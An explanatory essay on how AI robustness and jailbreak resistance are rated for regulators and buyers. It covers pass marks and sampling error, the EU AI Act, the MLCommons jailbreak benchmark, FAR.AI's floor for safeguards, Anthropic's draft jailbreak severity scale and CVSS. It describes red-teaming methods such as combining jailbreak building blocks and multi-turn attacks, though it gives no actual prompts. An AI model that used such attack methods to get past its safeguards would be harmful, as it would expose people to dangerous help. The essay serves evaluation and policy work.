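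A publisher can make a composite score more informative by stating the range of weights over which a ranking holds. For example, o1 ranks ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as long as risk gets less than about 69% of the weight. Moving a few percentage points of weight from cyberattacks to manipulation would reverse the order of xAI and Z.ai, so reporting them as tied would be more accurate.

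## Ratings for regulators and buyers

People who use robustness scores usually have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a hospital should buy a chatbot or whether a regulator should let a company sell it. A public rating can help them if it is based on tests of competing products under the same conditions and has a justifiable pass mark. It also has to stay informative once developers know what the test contains and start tailoring their products to it.

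### Pass marks

The payment card industry has used a pass mark for years. Approved companies scan the internet-facing systems of businesses that handle card payments, looking for known software flaws. Each flaw has a severity score from 0 to 10, and a business fails if the scan finds one that scores 4.0 or more. A flaw of 3.9 therefore has the same effect on the result as a flaw of 0.5.

A pass mark gives only a yes or no, but choosing a sensible one requires measuring degrees of robustness. Suppose a bank expects 1,000 attempts at fraud against its chatbot each month and loses $500 on every success. Lowering the highest acceptable attack success rate from 5% to 1% saves the bank up to $20,000 a month. If chatbots that meet the stricter mark cost $30,000 a month more, the bank should keep the looser one. A bank that loses $5,000 on each success should choose the stricter mark, because it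 could save up to $200,000 a month. Knowing only that attackers can break every chatbot on the market wouldn't help either bank decide.

Chance also affects the result when a product is close to the pass threshold. Suppose a regulator accepts an attack success rate of up to 5% and tries 200 independent attacks on each chatbot, passing those on which at most 10 succeed. A chatbot with a true rate of 7% will pass about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 4% will fail about as often. To be 95% confident that a chatbot's true rate is below 5%, the regulator would have to fail any chatbot on which more than 4 attacks succeed. But then a chatbot with a true rate of 3%, which is within the limit, would fail more than 70% of the time.

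Somebody has to decide whether the public or the developer should bear the risk created by this uncertainty. A larger test reduces that risk. With 2,000 attacks, the regulator could allow 83 successes at the same level of confidence, and the 3% chatbot would almost always pass.

### The EU AI Act and the ISO standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness. They must cope with errors, faults and attacks, including adversarial examples. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The Act therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree, but it sets no numerical threshold or formula. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

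Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers, so in practice the standard could settle what "appropriate" means. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for writing them. The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

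Article 15 doesn't cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots as such. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to carry out and document adversarial testing but, like Article 15, sets no pass mark.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. The first part (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove, for example, that a network's output stays within set limits throughout a stated range of inputs, a guarantee similar to a certified radius. The series sets no minimum result, so a company can follow it carefully and still prove only that its classifier tolerates changes too small to matter. The second part is also of little use to someone buying a chatbot, because formal methods don't yet work for large language models.

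Certification under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is easier to misread as evidence that a product is robust. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can have excellent procedures for finding and recording weaknesses in a product that still has many.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, has tried to build a common test for chatbots. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft version, v0.5. The testers give a model harmful requests in plain form and then give it the requests again with publicly known jailbreaks. The same automated judges assess both sets of answers. The headline measure is

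Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without jailbreaks − share of safe answers with jailbreaks

In October 2025, MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reported an average gap of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

Each model also gets one of five grades for each set of answers. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundaries between the grades at 46.3%, 23.1%, 7.7% and 0.1% unsafe answers. Under attack, none of the 39 text models did better than "Good", the middle grade. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 models, 29 by one grade and six by two. Five of those six fell from "Good" to "Poor", so their share of unsafe answers at least doubled.

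The other four models kept their grades, but jailbreaks may still have affected them. The three models in the table are invented.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no jailbreak | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Resilience Gap | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 22% | 14 points | Good, Good |
| B | 22% | 24% | 2 points | Good, Fair |
| C | 44% | 46% | 2 points | Fair, Fair |

Model A loses seven times as much safety as model B but keeps its grade, while B drops a grade because it was already close to a boundary. The gap, like the relative version of corruption error, favours models that do badly to begin with. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum acceptable gap for each type of harm before they release a product. With a limit of 10 points, A would fail and C would pass, although C gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under attack. A limit on unsafe answers would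 make more sense as a pass mark. The gap is more useful for measuring how much of a model's problem comes from jailbreaks.

Buyers can't yet use the benchmark to compare products. MLCommons tested only open-weight models and published the results without naming the models, as it does with all benchmarks still in development. It planned a full version with public leaderboards for early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a classification of jailbreaks and said this was "not a Benchmark release". Its website still listed v0.5 in June.

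The attacks are also single messages, whereas real attackers can hold a conversation. Cisco (2026) compared attack success rates for single messages and for conversations. The two rates differed by 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A pass mark based only on single messages could therefore admit one model and exclude another for reasons that don't hold in longer conversations.

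### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI has proposed a simpler instrument, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Timm and colleagues write that it is hard to say how robust a model should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They think a minimum is much easier to define. Under their standard, a model should withstand jailbreaks that people can easily find and that other developers already block in their own products. This makes it difficult for a company to object that the standard is impossible to meet.

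The standard covers help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. One working jailbreak is enough to show that a model is below the standard's floor. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were easy to break in FAR.AI's tests, are below it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but this doesn't prove that either model is secure. The testers tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of jailbreak building blocks, and none of the 1,500 was an adaptive attack. No number of failed jailbreaks can show how far above the floor a model is.

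The floor still depends on a choice of degree. Under the standard, easily found jailbreaks should not work "reliably", and the testers set the threshold at the 75% success rate that makes a jailbreak universal. With 72 requests, that is 54, so a jailbreak that works on 53 doesn't count against the model, even though it would give an attacker most of what they wanted. A model could pass with many jailbreaks just under the threshold, so 75% is fairly lenient.

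Changing which combinations the testers try may matter less. For Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues found that the ten pairs of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order whether the combinations were random or chosen by the expert, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But both sets of combinations used the same building blocks, so an entirely different kind of attack might produce another order.

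*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the Minimal Standard when they buy AI systems. The standard would suit that purpose fairly well, because it can exclude the weakest products without ranking the others. A government department would still need separate tests for its own risks. For example, a chatbot that reads emails from the public should also resist prompt injection, which the standard doesn't test.

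### Rating one jailbreak

Governments also have to judge how serious an individual jailbreak is, as the US government did before it used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Anthropic proposed an industry-wide severity scale when it announced the model's return on June 30. A few days later, Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reported that the company had published a draft. In the draft, Anthropic says that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

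The draft covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each one on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work for?
- How easily can someone who knows the jailbreak turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker discover or obtain it?

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is at level 0 whatever its other scores, even if it is well known.

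The first question makes a jailbreak's level depend on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. In Anthropic's example, no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be at level 0 even though the model's behaviour is identical.

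Ferreira compares the Frontier Model Forum's own severity scale, from November, to CVSS, the scale that security teams use for software flaws.

A severity scale rates individual flaws, so rating the system that contains them requires further evidence. Averaging the severity of known flaws can be badly misleading, because finding additional, less severe flaws lowers the average. If a product has one known flaw, rated 9.8, finding nine more rated 4.0 lowers the average to about 4.6. Counting known flaws isn't much better, because the count depends on how hard people have looked. The MLCommons benchmark and the Minimal Standard avoid this problem by using the same attacks on every model.

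Anthropic's first question is another reason to keep the two kinds of rating apart. If at least one widely available model will find a certain type of software flaw for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets Claude to do the same adds little danger and gets a low score. That score is reasonable for a government deciding how urgently to act, but Claude's safeguards have failed just as completely as if no other model would find the flaw. If buyers took the score as a rating of Claude, one developer's carelessly released model could make every other developer's models look more secure.

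### CVSS and arithmetic on categories

The payment industry bases its pass mark on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws. An analyst using version 3.1 classifies a flaw by, for example, whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet and whether its effect on confidentiality is none, low or high. The system assigns a number to each category and combines the numbers with a formula.

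For the damage a flaw does, let C, I and A be the effects on confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system works). Each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The formula first computes

impact = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Suppose flaw X has a high effect on confidentiality and no other effect, while flaw Y has a low effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. X has an impact of 0.56 and Y has an impact of 1 − 0.78³, or about 0.53. If both are as easy as possible to exploit over the internet, X scores 7.5 and Y scores 7.3.

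The categories have only an order. Replacing 0.22 with 0.25 keeps low between none and high, but it raises Y's impact to 0.58 and its score to 7.6, so Y now ranks as worse than X. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues argued more generally that nobody had justified the formula, either formally or with evidence, and that many organisations wrongly treat a severity score as a measure of risk.

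The designers of CVSS had experts sort real flaws into severity groups, then adjusted the formula to match. Defenders can therefore argue that the value 0.22 isn't arbitrary and that the numbers contain information about the sizes of the steps as well as their order. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the scores only as good as the experts' judgement. A difference of 0.2 between two flaws' scores is probably too small to mean anything.

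Version 4.0, from 2023, relies less on such a formula. Its designers grouped the possible combinations of categories into 270 sets and asked experts to compare them, so the experts only had to judge which of two flaws was worse. The designers then spread the ordered sets over the scale from 0 to 10. The order now has a clearer basis, but a flaw rated 8 still isn't twice as bad as one rated 4.

Anthropic's draft also adds up scores for ordered categories. The company describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, which partly justifies the addition. If each extra point on any question made a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two jailbreaks with the same total would be equally dangerous. Scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1 total 7, as do scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2. But if a point on the first question makes a jailbreak ten times as dangerous and a point on the others only three times, the first jailbreak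 is about 37 times as dangerous as the second. Anthropic would need evidence about what a point is worth on each question to rule this out. Until then, the levels are best read as rough priorities, with the reasons for each score beside them.

Security teams also use two alternatives that Resilient Cyber considers as models for jailbreaks. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, and observers can later check the estimate against what happened. SSVC is a decision tree that ends in a recommended action, such as fixing the flaw immediately, not a number. It doesn't measure how much worse one flaw is than another, so the objection to arithmetic doesn't apply to it.

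### Gaming and ageing

Once a rating affects sales, developers have a reason to raise their scores in ways that don't make their products safer. The simplest way is to repeat the test. In the earlier example with 200 attacks, a chatbot with a true attack success rate of 7% had about a one in six chance of meeting a 5% limit. A developer who can take the test five times, with new attacks each time, has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. A rating body can prevent this by publishing every attempt.

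Developers can also train on the test. MLCommons divides the requests in its ordinary safety benchmark into a practice set for developers and a hidden official set. But Goel and colleagues took the requests for the jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so some models may have been trained on them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes, such as the harmless question about adult websites that one jailbreak study counted as a forbidden request. A rating body could let independent reviewers inspect the hidden items and publish a sample, or release old items when it replaces them.

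Training on the test is less of a problem when the test only sets a minimum. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use their method to generate millions of jailbreaks and improve their safeguards with them. A model that learns to resist these jailbreaks has closed the gaps that the Minimal Standard is meant to close. But passing would then be weaker evidence that the model resists other attacks, just as training on noisy patches improved scores on ImageNet-C more than on unfamiliar corruptions.

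A rating can also become outdated without anyone gaming it, because attackers invent new methods and developers change their products. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological weakness that FAR.AI's expert found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains, so neither version's rating would have been a safe guide to the other. Goel and colleagues recommend repeating the test when a model changes or a new class of attack appears. Artificial Analysis keeps the launch results of its Safety Index in a dated article and the current ones on a separate leaderboard, so buyers can at least tell which results they are looking at.

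### Who runs the ratings

Most organisations that publish ratings have an interest in the results. Cisco and Gray Swan sell AI security services, so they may benefit if models look insecure. Anthropic drafted a severity scale after the government had restricted Anthropic's own model over a jailbreak. The MLCommons paper has co-authors from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it tests models for many of the developers it might rate.

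These interests are a good reason to want published methods and tests that a competitor or a university can repeat, though they don't show that any of the results are wrong. Most of the organisations with the skill to attack leading models work in or for the industry, so excluding everyone with an interest would leave few competent testers.

Without ratings, even flawed ones, companies have often judged themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave describes developers who dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide alone when to fix them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. If a commitment has no threshold, a company can meet it whatever its tests find.

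A large number of tests doesn't guarantee a common one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It also notes that the British government's AI institute had published results for five models without naming them. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House also decided not to release its framework for evaluating the most capable models. The framework may help officials, but a hospital can't use it to choose a chatbot, and outside researchers can't check it for mistakes.

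An imperfect common test can still separate products whose scores are as far apart as those of Grok and Claude. When two products score a few points apart, the test might do more harm than good, because a buyer could choose between them based on noise.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, says AI has "no common measuring stick". It calls on government agencies to define hazard levels based on the danger a model poses, each with its own required safeguards, following the example of nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A model that could help design a biological weapon would then need stronger safeguards than one that couldn't, which is more sensible than a single pass mark for every product. But these safeguards would be harder to inspect than a laboratory's doors and air filters, because an inspector who confirms that a chatbot has a filter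 must still find out how often attackers get past it.
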